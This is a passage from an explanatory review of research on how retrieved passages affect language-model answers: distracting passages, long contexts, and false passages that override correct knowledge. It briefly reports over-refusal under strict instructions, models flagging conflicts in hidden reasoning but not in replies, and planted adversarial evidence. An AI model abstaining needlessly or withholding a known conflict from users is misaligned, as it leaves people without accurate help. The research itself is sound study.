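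Another question was when a car first had an airbag. The answer in the gold passage was the 1970s, but Qwen2.5-7B answered 1987 because a second passage described the 1987 Porsche 944 Turbo as the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard equipment. In both cases, the misleading passage matches the question in all but one condition. The broadcasts were not the first, and the Porsche was first only in having both airbags as standard.

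This also helps to explain why, among passages without the answer, those that the retriever ranked higher had a higher average DE, and why adding a reranker raised the average further in the top five positions. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant passage ranks high because it closely resembles an answer, and that the same resemblance then misleads the model. A reranker may still improve a system overall, since it also moves gold passages up, but when it fails, the irrelevant passages it leaves at the top are likely to be the most distracting ones.

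### Distraction beside a gold passage

To test whether DE predicts errors, Amiraz and colleagues put a distracting passage in the prompt with a gold one. They called a distracting passage hard if its DE was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2, and averaged the results over both orders of the two passages. With the gold passage alone, the seven models correctly answered between 78.5 and 84.1 per cent of questions from Natural Questions. Adding a weak passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and adding a hard one lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The three 3-billion-parameter models each lost more than 11 points with hard passages. Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.9 points, only slightly less than the 6.7 lost by an 8-billion-parameter model. Some "hard" passages were probably harmless but had a high DE because the model had answered from memory, so the average may understate the harm from passages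 that do mislead.

Model size made more difference when the passage denied the wrong answer. The song "On the Road Again" comes from the film *Honeysuckle Rose*. One of the written passages called it a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though the prompt also contained the gold passage. The misconception passage had a DE of at least 0.97 for the three smallest models but only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

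Unnecessary retrieval is often a harder test, because the prompt may contain no passage with the answer, leaving the model's memory as the only source. A training experiment in the same study suggests how much this matters. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages chosen to be highly distracting. In half of the examples, one of the five passages contained the answer, and in the rest none did. They then tested the models on other question sets, including the trivia collection TriviaQA. When no passage contained the answer, the training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 39.8 to 68.9 per cent. Eight hundred unrelated questions cannot have taught it that much trivia, so many of the answers it had missed must already have been in its memory. Part of the original failure may have come from the prompt, which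 told the model to answer from the passages.

The largest overall gain over training on ordinary retrieved passages was about 7.5 percentage points, for Llama-3.2-3B on the WebQA dataset. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because a third of the test cases had specially selected distracting passages like those used in the training. With ordinary retrieved passages, the gain on WebQA was 3.9 points, and on Natural Questions the model scored lower after this training than after the ordinary kind (46.7 against 50.4 per cent).

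### Whether unrelated passages can help

The term "distracting" comes from an earlier study by Cuconasu and colleagues. They gave models a gold passage and added either distracting passages, which the retriever scored highly but which lacked the answer, or random passages from Wikipedia. With the gold passage alone, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 56.4 per cent of 10,000 questions correctly. With one distracting passage placed before the gold one, it answered 42.8 per cent correctly, a relative fall of about a quarter. Accuracy fell further, to 40.7 per cent, when the distracting passage came from a retriever trained to tell gold passages from similar ones without the answer. This fits the later finding that the irrelevant passages stronger retrievers return are more distracting.

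The second, surprising result was that random passages, and even strings of random words, sometimes improved accuracy. The model that wrongly named Han Solo as the Millennium Falcon's previous owner gave the right answer, Lando Calrissian, when passages about the novelist Richard Yates and the versions of Android came before the gold passage. Across all questions, four random passages raised MPT's accuracy from 21.5 to 29.3 per cent. In a more realistic test with four retrieved passages, adding 15 random ones raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7 to 25.3 per cent, a relative gain of 35 per cent.

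The benefit was inconsistent. Adding a single random passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 48.6 per cent, and only 12 or more produced a clear gain. Llama 2 did much worse when the random passages came between the gold passage and the question. Random passages never improved Falcon-7B's performance when it had the gold passage. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that models sometimes concentrate their attention too narrowly and that random text spreads it out, but said they could not settle the question.

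A simpler explanation is that the original prompt made the models fail when it was short. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced both results and then changed the set-up. The original set-up asked for at most five tokens, cut the output off at 15, allowed "NO-RES" in place of an answer, and left out the chat format that the models had learned in training. With this set-up, Llama 3 answered 14.6 per cent of questions correctly with the gold passage alone and 68.7 per cent with 12 random passages added. However, 73.6 per cent of its outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by part of the instructions, and adding passages made this kind of failure rarer.

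Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens of output and removed the "NO-RES" option. Five models scored between 81 and 87 per cent with the gold passage alone, and adding 14 random passages lowered their accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a differently worded prompt, Qwen2.5 still gained about two points from random passages, but the other four models lost accuracy. The gain from noise therefore came mostly from the test conditions, at least when a gold passage was present. They did not repeat the more realistic experiment, with retrieved passages, under the improved conditions.

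They did not repeat the experiment with distracting passages under those conditions either. The relative fall of a quarter was therefore measured in a set-up where Llama 2 scored 56 per cent with a gold passage, although better prompting could have raised that to about 81. Amiraz and colleagues used newer models and a plainer prompt, so the losses of 6 to 11.5 points they measured are a better guide.

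Adding fourteen unrelated passages lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by only 0.2 points, which also counts against Pandey's suggestion that added context harms small models whatever its quality. The comparison is loose because the prompt in that test contained a gold passage, whereas Pandey looked at answers that models gave from memory.

### Topic and length in newer models

Adding a related passage makes the prompt longer, so a drop in accuracy could come from the passage's content or from the added length. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with 270 questions about 85 long documents, such as reports and manuals. A model received the source document alone, or with two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each. In one version, the added documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer. In the other, they came from the sets collected for other questions,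 so they had similar lengths and origins but usually a different topic.

| Correct answers (%) | Source alone | 2 on topic | 2 random | 4 on topic | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Only gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, did consistently worse with documents on the same topic. The gap between the two versions was 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 with four, or about 8 and 11 questions. Pooled across both document counts, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016). Gemini's scores hardly changed, and Grok's fell only with four added documents. Luo and colleagues ran each test once and call their result directional, which seems right.

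With two added documents, the median prompt was about 28,000 characters longer when the documents were related than when they were random. That probably doesn't explain the gap for gpt-5-mini, whose accuracy did not fall when two random documents added about 135,000 characters. Models were told to reply "Not answerable" if the documents lacked the answer, and such replies were scored as wrong, so some of the losses may be over-refusals rather than answers taken from the wrong document.

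*UNREAL* (2026) reports the same pattern on NoLiMa, a test of finding facts in long texts. With the gold passage always in the prompt, retrieved distractors lowered the score more than the same number of random passages did, and the gap widened as more passages were added. Neither study found evidence that random text helps.

### The number and position of passages

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer, but it also adds more that do not, and much of the benefit can be lost. In tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, BM25's top passage contained the answer for 29.7 per cent of questions, and its top ten did for 66.6 per cent. Llama 2's accuracy rose only from 20.1 to 24.5 per cent, although the restrictive prompt must be partly responsible for the small gain.

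The first distracting passage seems to cause most of the loss in accuracy. When the gold passage was next to the question, adding one distracting passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy by 13.6 points, and adding another 17 lowered it by only 5.0 more. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) also reports that distracting text has a nonlinear effect in long contexts. If this pattern holds generally, a system that filters out half of its distracting passages may recover much less than half of the lost accuracy. Losses measured by string matching may be unreliable, however. In the same paper's sample of 200 responses to HotpotQA questions, string matching marked 36 as wrong that were correct in meaning.

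The position of the gold passage also matters. With 18 distracting passages, Llama 2 answered 37.8 per cent of questions correctly when the gold passage came just before the question, 23.5 per cent when it came first, and 18.0 per cent when it was in the middle. Other researchers had already described this weakness as "lost in the middle". The order of passages is easy to change, yet in this test it made a larger difference than removing most of the distracting passages would have. Mazuryk and colleagues obtained almost the same figures, but again with the original prompt and the same early models, so the gap may be smaller in current systems.

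### Weak evidence and invented answers

A passage can also lead a model to answer a question that it should have declined. This can happen in assistants that store notes about past conversations and retrieve them later as context. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stored notes. One warns that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. Another records that a friend of the user took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The third is a general rule to recommend common painkillers for headaches. When the user has a headache and asks about ibuprofen, the friend's experience and the general rule match the question closely, but the asthma warning may rank too low to be retrieved. Without the warning, the model can confidently recommend ibuprofen based on the other two notes.

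Ha and colleagues classified errors of this kind in a sample of 300 wrong answers from existing memory systems. In a "false-positive retrieval", the retrieved notes are on the right topic but lack the required information. In a "context overextension", the model draws an unsupported conclusion from partial or weak evidence. Both labels apply when the conversation did not answer the question and the model should have abstained. In cases of "distracting context", the conversation did answer the question, but irrelevant notes cause the model to answer incorrectly. A "spurious inference stored" happens earlier, when the system guesses something from a conversation and saves the guess as a fact.

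For questions without an answer in the conversation, 97.7 per cent of the errors began when the system wrote its notes, rather than when it retrieved or used them. Stored guesses are dangerous because they no longer look like guesses when the system retrieves them. But the method assigned each error to the earliest stage that went wrong. If the system stored an unsupported note and later read too much into it, only the first mistake counted, so the figure doesn't show that models handle weak evidence well. For questions that the conversation did answer, 63.8 per cent of the errors began at retrieval. GPT-5.2 assigned the detailed labels, and human checkers agreed with 93 per cent of them.

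In one research team's system, retrieving more notes raised average accuracy, because the notes more often included the right one, but it also made the model less likely to abstain on questions without an answer. A longer context contains more material that is almost relevant, which gives the model more chances to build an answer from it.

The same trend appears with ordinary documents. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of made-up facts and tested 35 open-weight models on them. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or details that a document left out, so any specific answer was invented. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.19 per cent of these questions, and other leading models to 5 to 7 per cent. The rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens,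 and at 200,000 it exceeded 10 per cent for all 11 models that could take an input that long. Accuracy on the whole test also fell. GLM 4.5, one of the strongest models, dropped from about 97 per cent at 32,000 tokens to about 87 per cent at 128,000. However, the longer inputs contained more documents of the same kinds, and therefore more potential distractors. The results show what happens when a system adds documents, but not whether length by itself caused the errors.

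### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length. They split short arithmetic, general knowledge and programming problems into two parts, the information needed to solve the problem and the question. They then inserted irrelevant text between the parts, at first using essays by the investor Paul Graham.

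A model might fail such a test because it cannot find the information, so the researchers asked it, in a separate run, to recite the problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from the MMLU exam benchmark perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them still fell by 24.2 per cent. On a simpler task, adding up three of 50 listed numbers, its score fell by 59 points from 96 per cent with only 7,000 tokens.

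Essays could still distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. One problem says that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 + 46. Without the added space, the model worked out that x3 is 146. With 25,000 space tokens before the question, it wrote that x2 equals 100, then three steps later that it did not have the value of x2. Across four tasks, adding 30,000 space tokens lowered the scores of Llama and a second small model, Mistral-7B, by at least 7 points on each task and by up to 48.

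In the next control, Du and colleagues masked the inserted tokens from attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens as it writes. The model could then use only the words in the short version, but the position numbers of the information and the question were 30,000 apart. Accuracy still fell by 7.9 to 50 points. No text remained to distract the model, so the distance must have caused the loss. The researchers connect this with earlier work attributing such losses to the biased sample of positions that models get in training.

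To separate the effect of length from that of distance, the researchers also put the blank space before everything else, which left the information right beside the question. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, and they conclude that length does harm regardless of position. But the spaces in this version were not masked, so the model could still attend to them, and 30,000 spaces in a row are unusual input for any model. The other control removed the distracting tokens but kept the distance. Since neither control removed both, the two losses may have different causes.

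The recitation test shows that a model can find the information when told to recite it, but not that it does so while solving the problem. In the proposed remedy, the model first recites the relevant information, then receives a new, short prompt containing only that text and the question. On school arithmetic problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays inserted, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. Shortening the prompt doesn't explain all of the improvement, because recitation also raised the score from 70.6 to 76.2 per cent when there was no inserted text. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the method added up to 4 points on questions about sets of documents. But the method depends on accurate recitation. On the same questions, open models often failed to find the right text, and the method made their answers worse.

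### How much length matters to stronger models

The commercial models that Du and colleagues tested were less affected by blank space. With 30,000 space tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on the arithmetic problems, 3.1 on programming and 1.0 on MMLU, and still added up numbers perfectly. Google's Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU but gained 6.2 on arithmetic. The results for Anthropic's Claude are hard to use. Its figures for adding numbers and for programming are identical at every length, which is almost certainly a copying error, and the text and the table name different versions of the model. The table also shows Claude falling from 82.2 to 14.6 per cent on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so if the lower figure is right, the model probably failed to answer in the required form.

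All of these models are now old. In *MUDDLE*, adding four random documents roughly tripled the length of the prompt, from about 116,000 to 362,000 characters, and lowered the scores of the three newer models by between 1.5 and 3.7 points. These losses are far smaller than those of Llama and Mistral, even though the added text was real documents rather than blank space.

The penalty may be even smaller for the strongest models. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested frontier models on long tasks while repeatedly condensing what they had read and done to keep the context short. The models lost little or no accuracy. If long contexts still did them serious harm, their results should have improved, unless condensing lost enough useful information to cancel out the benefit. Some selective systems do improve results. In *UNREAL*, reading only selected parts of the text gave better answers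 on LOFT, another long-context benchmark, than reading all of it, but the full text contained distracting material as well as extra length. On frontier open-weight models, a token generated late in a long context can cost up to seven times as much as an early one. That cost may now be a stronger reason than accuracy for leaving out text that is merely unrelated.

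## When a passage contradicts what the model already knows

Some passages contain an answer that differs from the model's own. To study these knowledge conflicts, researchers typically ask a model a question without passages and record its answer. Then they find or write a passage that supports a different answer, put it in the prompt, ask again, and count how often the model switches.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used an early version of this experiment. They took a sentence stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered Germany. They summarised such results with a "memorization ratio":

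M = p(original) / [p(original) + p(substitute)]

Here p(original) is the share of questions on which the model kept the original answer, and p(substitute) is the share on which it gave the substitute from the altered passage. The ratio excludes questions on which the model gave any other answer.

A high switch rate is bad when the passages are false and the model's original answers were right, but good when the passages correct the model's mistakes, which is the purpose of retrieval. A model that ignored every passage would get a perfect score on a test that paired false passages with questions it could already answer, but it would gain nothing from retrieval.

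Some experiments mix questions the model had answered correctly from memory with questions it had answered wrongly. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, kept both kinds, and GPT-4 had answered 49 per cent of one question set wrongly. In one example, the answer from memory named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Because some switches to the passage's answer correct an error, the overall switch rate in such experiments is a poor measure of harm.

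### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured the two cases separately. They collected nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and years, names and places from Wikipedia. Each question came with a text containing the answer, and they replaced that answer with false ones. They multiplied doses, records and figures in the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. For names and places, they had a language model write slight, significant and comical changes. For example, Miami became Fort Lauderdale (slight), the invented city of Marisole (significant) and "Miameme" (comical).

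Six models answered each question with no text, with the true text, and with altered versions of it. The prompt was a simple instruction to use the retrieved context to answer.

| | Memory right, text wrong: switched to text (%) | Memory right, text wrong: kept answer (%) | Memory right, text wrong: third answer (%) | Text right, memory wrong: switched to text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
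| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 26.3 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 13.7 | 84.1 |

GPT-4o changed 67 per cent of its right answers and Claude Opus changed 42 per cent, counting switches to a third answer as well as to the passage's false value. The paper's summary says that models override correct knowledge more than 60 per cent of the time, but only the two OpenAI models switched to the false value that often. The paper also lists a "context bias" for each model that is exactly half the rate in the first column, apparently because it divides the errors by the total number of cases in both kinds of conflict.

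All six models accepted true values far more often than false ones, but they may not have recognised the truth. Many of the false values were absurd and none of the true ones were, so a model could have done fairly well just by rejecting odd-looking values. On an equal mix of the two kinds of conflict, a model that always copied the text would score 50 per cent, as would one that always ignored it. Claude Opus scored 74.3 per cent, GPT-4o 61.5 and Llama 3 exactly 50.

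The size of the error clearly affected whether GPT-4o accepted it. The reference text gives 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It kept that answer when the altered text gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but switched to 45 mg when the text gave 45. When asked for the birthplace of a man born in Simferopol, in Crimea, it accepted Sevastopol, a real city nearby, but not "Simpsonsopolis". The average switch rate therefore depends on the mix of subtle and wild errors the researchers chose. Real documents probably contain more subtle errors than wild ones.

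Wu and colleagues also found that models switched to the passage's answer less often when they were more confident in their first answer, as measured by the average probability of its words. The switch rate fell by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points for each 10-point rise in probability, depending on the subject and the model. This is a limited effect, since even at the steepest rate, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the switch rate by only 18 points.

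### Why early studies disagreed

Longpre and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on memory and ignore what they read, but Xie and colleagues found that models are highly receptive to passages that contradict what they already know. Part of the disagreement is because the two groups tested different kinds of model.

Longpre and colleagues mainly used T5, a Google model that they had further trained on Natural Questions, so much of its memory consisted of answers it had recently learned from that dataset. Its memorization ratio was 29.5 per cent on questions from its training set and 1.5 per cent on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. The 1.5 per cent figure is weak evidence that the model defers to the passage, because the researchers selected questions it answered correctly with the unaltered passage rather than questions it answered correctly with no passage.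 It may have had no memory of those answers.

The memorization ratio also rose with model size. On questions like those in training, it went from under 15 per cent for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50 per cent for one with 11 billion. The ratio was also higher when the passages used in training had often lacked the answer, since training on unhelpful passages does little to teach a model to use them.

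The best-tested explanation is the quality of the false passage. Replacing a name can leave the rest of the text pointing to the original answer. Xie and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there. ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C., which is arguably a sensible reading of a garbled sentence. They then had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting the false answer. One passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites an official government website and mentions a royal palace. With passages like these, the same models that had kept their original answers usually switched. When given two such passages, ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer in 96 per cent of the cases where it chose either that or its original answer, and GPT-4 did so in 91 per cent.

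The written passages were more coherent than the edited ones, but they also contained arguments for their answer and citations to authorities, so the comparison does not show which of these differences mattered most. The prompt also included an instruction to answer from the passage, so models that gave the passage's answer were following that instruction.

Adding passages that support the model's own answer makes it less likely to switch. When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage for that answer and one against it, the memorization ratio was about 65 per cent for GPT-4 and 43 per cent for ChatGPT. With two passages for and one against, the ratios rose to 91 and 86 per cent. The researchers call this preference for passages that match memory "confirmation bias", but it seems reasonable for GPT-4 to prefer an answer supported by both its memory and a passage. The effect of order is harder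 to defend. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a ratio of 33 per cent when the supporting passage came first and 83 per cent when it came last.

In *ClashEval*, adding four related documents alongside the altered one cut GPT-4o's switch rate from 58 to 38 per cent, perhaps because some of them supported the true answer. But when the original text was right and the model's memory was wrong, adding documents also reduced the share of corrections Claude Opus accepted, from 90 to 78 per cent.

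### The effect of the instructions

The wording of the prompt can matter more than any of these factors. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on PopQA questions, mostly about films, books and people. The plainest prompt was a single false sentence, such as one saying that David Nutter directed a certain film, followed by the question of who directed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 per cent.

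These rates cover all the questions, including those the models could not answer alone (GPT-5.5 could answer 62 per cent). For the questions a model could answer alone, Jeripity Venkata reports figures only for a prompt that first repeated the model's earlier answer. GPT-5.5 still changed its answer on 98.2 per cent of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 93.2 per cent.

On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata then changed only the instructions. When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. When they were instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate of false answers fell to 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 per cent for Gemini. It fell less for the two open-weight models, to 51 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 71 per cent for DeepSeek V3.

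The commercial models had evidently retained the right answers despite the false sentence. A bare statement followed by a question about it looks much like a reading exercise, so repeating the statement is a reasonable response. A switch rate near 100 per cent in such a test therefore shows how a model responds to an ambiguous request, but not necessarily what it would do with a doubtful web page.

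Presenting the disagreement in a conversation also affected the results. When GPT-5.5's first answer appeared as its own earlier turn and the user then presented a source that disagreed, the model switched answers 84 per cent of the time overall and 71 per cent of the time for the most famous subjects.

Telling a model to rely on its memory does not always work so well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions and told it to use only its own knowledge. It chose its earlier answer 89.2 per cent of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, but only 33.7 per cent when a plausible passage disagreed. With a deliberately implausible passage, the figure was 71.8 per cent. The passages were fuller and more realistic than Jeripity Venkata's single sentences, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Many of the questions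 also came from sets in which real sources disagree, so the model may sometimes have switched to an equally good answer.

GPT-5.2 can also rely too little on a passage, even though it relies too much on passages in another task. When Sun and colleagues told it to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when the passage agreed with the model's prior knowledge.

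### Rates in recent models

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to medical questions that a model had answered correctly. Across 11 model configurations, 51.5 per cent of the right answers became wrong. 45.4 per cent of the right answers changed to the option that the false sentence supported, so most of the changes were not random instability.

The loss fell to 18.7 per cent when the prompt contained a true sentence for the right option as well as a false one for every other option. This setup is closer to retrieving several sources, though the sentences were written for the test, not retrieved. A panel of clinicians and clinical researchers checked a sample of the questions and judged the original answer still correct in 84 per cent of them. In the rest, changing the answer may sometimes have been justified.

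The effect of a false claim depended heavily on its apparent source. Models lost 18.5 per cent of their right answers when the claim came from a patient, 65.2 per cent when it was a plain statement, and 69.5 per cent when it appeared to come from a guideline or another clinical document. Trusting a guideline over a patient's guess is sensible, but it can mislead a model when the document is false. A warning that the added material might be false or misleading reduced the loss by only 10 to 14 points in the three models that Zhou and colleagues tested with it.

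Longer reasoning before answering had mixed effects.

| Right answers lost to one false sentence (%) | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.6 | 36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.6 | 39.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.5 | 54.0 |

With extra reasoning, Flash-Lite was more accurate on the original questions but also lost many more of its right answers. A model can use reasoning to check a claim against what it knows or to build an argument on that claim.

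The written reasoning may not reveal which of these happened. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared explanations from eight model configurations, three of them reasoning models, when the same model gave opposite answers under different instructions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same facts about Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer who discovered comets, then accepted a document calling him a politician in one case and rejected it in the other. Explanations for opposite answers scored 0.78 for similarity, close to the 0.82 for explanations of the same answer, while unrelated explanations scored 0.14. There were only 71 pairs with opposite answers, too few for firm comparisons between models.

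Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models on exam questions in psychology, economics and health. The researchers used only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. For each question, they had a language model write an encyclopedia-style document supporting a wrong option. Taken together, the five models adopted the document's answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers more often than the others.

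Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the reply, so a user who saw only the reply would miss it. Models that mentioned the conflict in the reply were much more likely to keep the right answer.

In a more realistic test, Luo, Rath and colleagues asked the models to use the false document in a task such as updating a hospital's emergency protocol. The models almost always pointed out the problem when they had rated a document as highly implausible, but did so only about a quarter of the time for the documents they had rated most plausible.

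Other recent work also finds that well-made falsehoods mislead models. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), repeatedly refined false evidence lowered the accuracy with which seven models, including GPT-5, judged whether claims were true, by between 44 and 83 per cent in relative terms. Models may resist false evidence better on topics that have received a lot of public attention. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports that models did better on COVID-19 misinformation than on other health topics, and suggests that developers may have trained them more carefully on it.

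In all these tests, the researchers supplied the false text. The damage in ordinary use also depends on how often retrieval returns false text. If retrieval returned a convincing false passage for 2 per cent of the questions the model already answers correctly, and the model switched to the false answer half the time, it would lose 1 per cent of its right answers. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about their own rates. A high switch rate is most worrying where false pages are common or where someone has a reason to plant them.

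### Whether a model should follow its sources

Researchers disagree about which answer should count as right in these experiments. Longpre and colleagues count a model as wrong if it answers "Germany" when the passage names Taiwan. For similarly altered passages, *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) also counts the substituted name as correct.

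A company's current prices, a patient's records and last week's election result may all contradict what a model learned in training. Experimenters can't easily collect thousands of facts that changed after training, so they invent changes. Even a plainly false passage can then stand in for something the model could not have known. A model that follows its sources gives answers that a reader can check against them. If it mixes in its own memory without saying so, the reader can't tell where a statement came from.

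Following the passage matters most for facts that change over time, but models may be especially likely to resist passages about them. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that whether a fact changes predicts a model's resistance to a passage better than the popularity of its subject does.

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite, calling for "situated faithfulness", which means that a model should weigh its confidence in its own answer against the reliability of the text and give the correct answer whichever source it comes from. They average accuracy with true passages and accuracy with false ones, so a model cannot score well by always copying. Some of the false passages came from mistaken posts people had written on Reddit. The models they tested relied too heavily on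 supplied text, whether or not it was accurate.

The better policy depends partly on how often the passage is right. Consider only conflicts in which either the passage or the model's memory is correct, and let r be the share in which it is the passage. Then

accuracy = r × (share of corrections accepted) + (1 − r) × (share of right answers kept)

With the *ClashEval* rates, Claude Opus would score 0.901r + 0.585(1 − r), where r is the share of conflicts in which the passage is right. A system that always copied the passage would score r. Claude Opus therefore does better than copying only if the passage is wrong in at least about 14 per cent of conflicts. For GPT-4o, which kept fewer of its right answers, the threshold is about 23 per cent. These thresholds come from artificial errors and would differ for real ones, but they show why both sides can be right about different systems.

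A model should nearly always follow a company's own price list, or a document it has been asked to summarise, over its own memory. The same is true when it turns a table of data into sentences. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested this last task with true and false facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. The false facts lowered output quality by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, although the effect was three to four times larger when a different automatic judge scored the output.

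A system should give the model's memory more weight when it searches the open web for well-established facts. If the model is usually right about them, a large share of the conflicts will come from errors in the pages. A new medical guideline should replace what the model learned, but an anonymous post should not, so the system has to take into account the date and origin of the text as well as its content.

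Luo, Rath and colleagues favour telling the user about the conflict. A model can report the figure in the document and add that it differs from the accepted one. This suits both sides better than silently choosing one figure, and it lets someone with access to the original source check which is right. On most benchmarks, though, only one short answer is allowed, so a model gets no credit for reporting the conflict.

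### Training models to trust the context

Developers can make a model follow its passages more closely by training it on altered ones. Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted names to T5's training data and treated the substituted name as the correct answer. The memorization ratio fell from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent on the training questions, and from 27.1 to 1.9 per cent on new questions with familiar answers.

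The training also improved the model's reading. With unaltered passages, accuracy rose from 32.9 to 40.0 per cent on questions with unfamiliar answers, and from 21.4 to 25.8 per cent on questions about news articles. Accuracy fell by six points on the training questions, presumably because the model relied less on answers it had memorised.

Longpre and colleagues count the lower ratio as a success, but it looks like a loss if the original answer is true and the passage is false. When the model gave one of the two answers, it gave the false passage's answer 70.5 per cent of the time before the extra training and 97.4 per cent after. They scored the substituted name as correct, so their evaluation could not measure this harm.

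The training method makes this outcome likely. On every altered example, the model earns the reward by copying from the passage, not by answering from memory. It is never rewarded for rejecting a passage, even though all the altered passages are false. The model therefore learns to copy, but not to tell a reliable passage from an unreliable one. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses altered passages for the same purpose and also describes the opposite risk. Training on many questions that the model can already answer strengthens its reliance on memory, so it may ignore passages it needs.

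Strict instructions can do similar harm without any training. *In RAG We Trust?* tested a model that answered 83.7 per cent of the questions correctly with no passages. When the researchers told it to answer only from the context and gave it three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs.

Attempts to stop models from trusting passages too much often make them worse at using good ones. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5-14B fell from 91.5 per cent correct without passages to 42.0 per cent with misleading ones, even though it was instructed to put the truth first. Some existing remedies recovered more of the true answers but made the model substantially worse at questions it should have answered from the passage. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) describes a newer training method meant to teach models both to resist misleading passages and to use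 good ones. Its tests mix correct passages with wrong, irrelevant and self-contradictory ones, so a model that always copied the passage or always ignored it would not score well.

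## How memory and retrieved text combine inside the model

A language model does not choose once between a passage and its own memory. Both can affect every token it writes. The result looks roughly like a mixture of two probability distributions over the next token, one from the weights and one from the passages:

output = w × memory + (1 − w) × retrieved text

Suppose the question is which city last hosted the Summer Olympics, and the model's training data ends before the 2024 Games. With invented figures and only three possible words, the distributions might be:

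| | Tokyo | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Retrieved text | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Output with passages | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

A model that always writes its most probable word would answer "Paris". Memory counts slightly more than the passages here (the weight w is about 0.53), but the passages favour "Paris" more strongly than memory favours "Tokyo".

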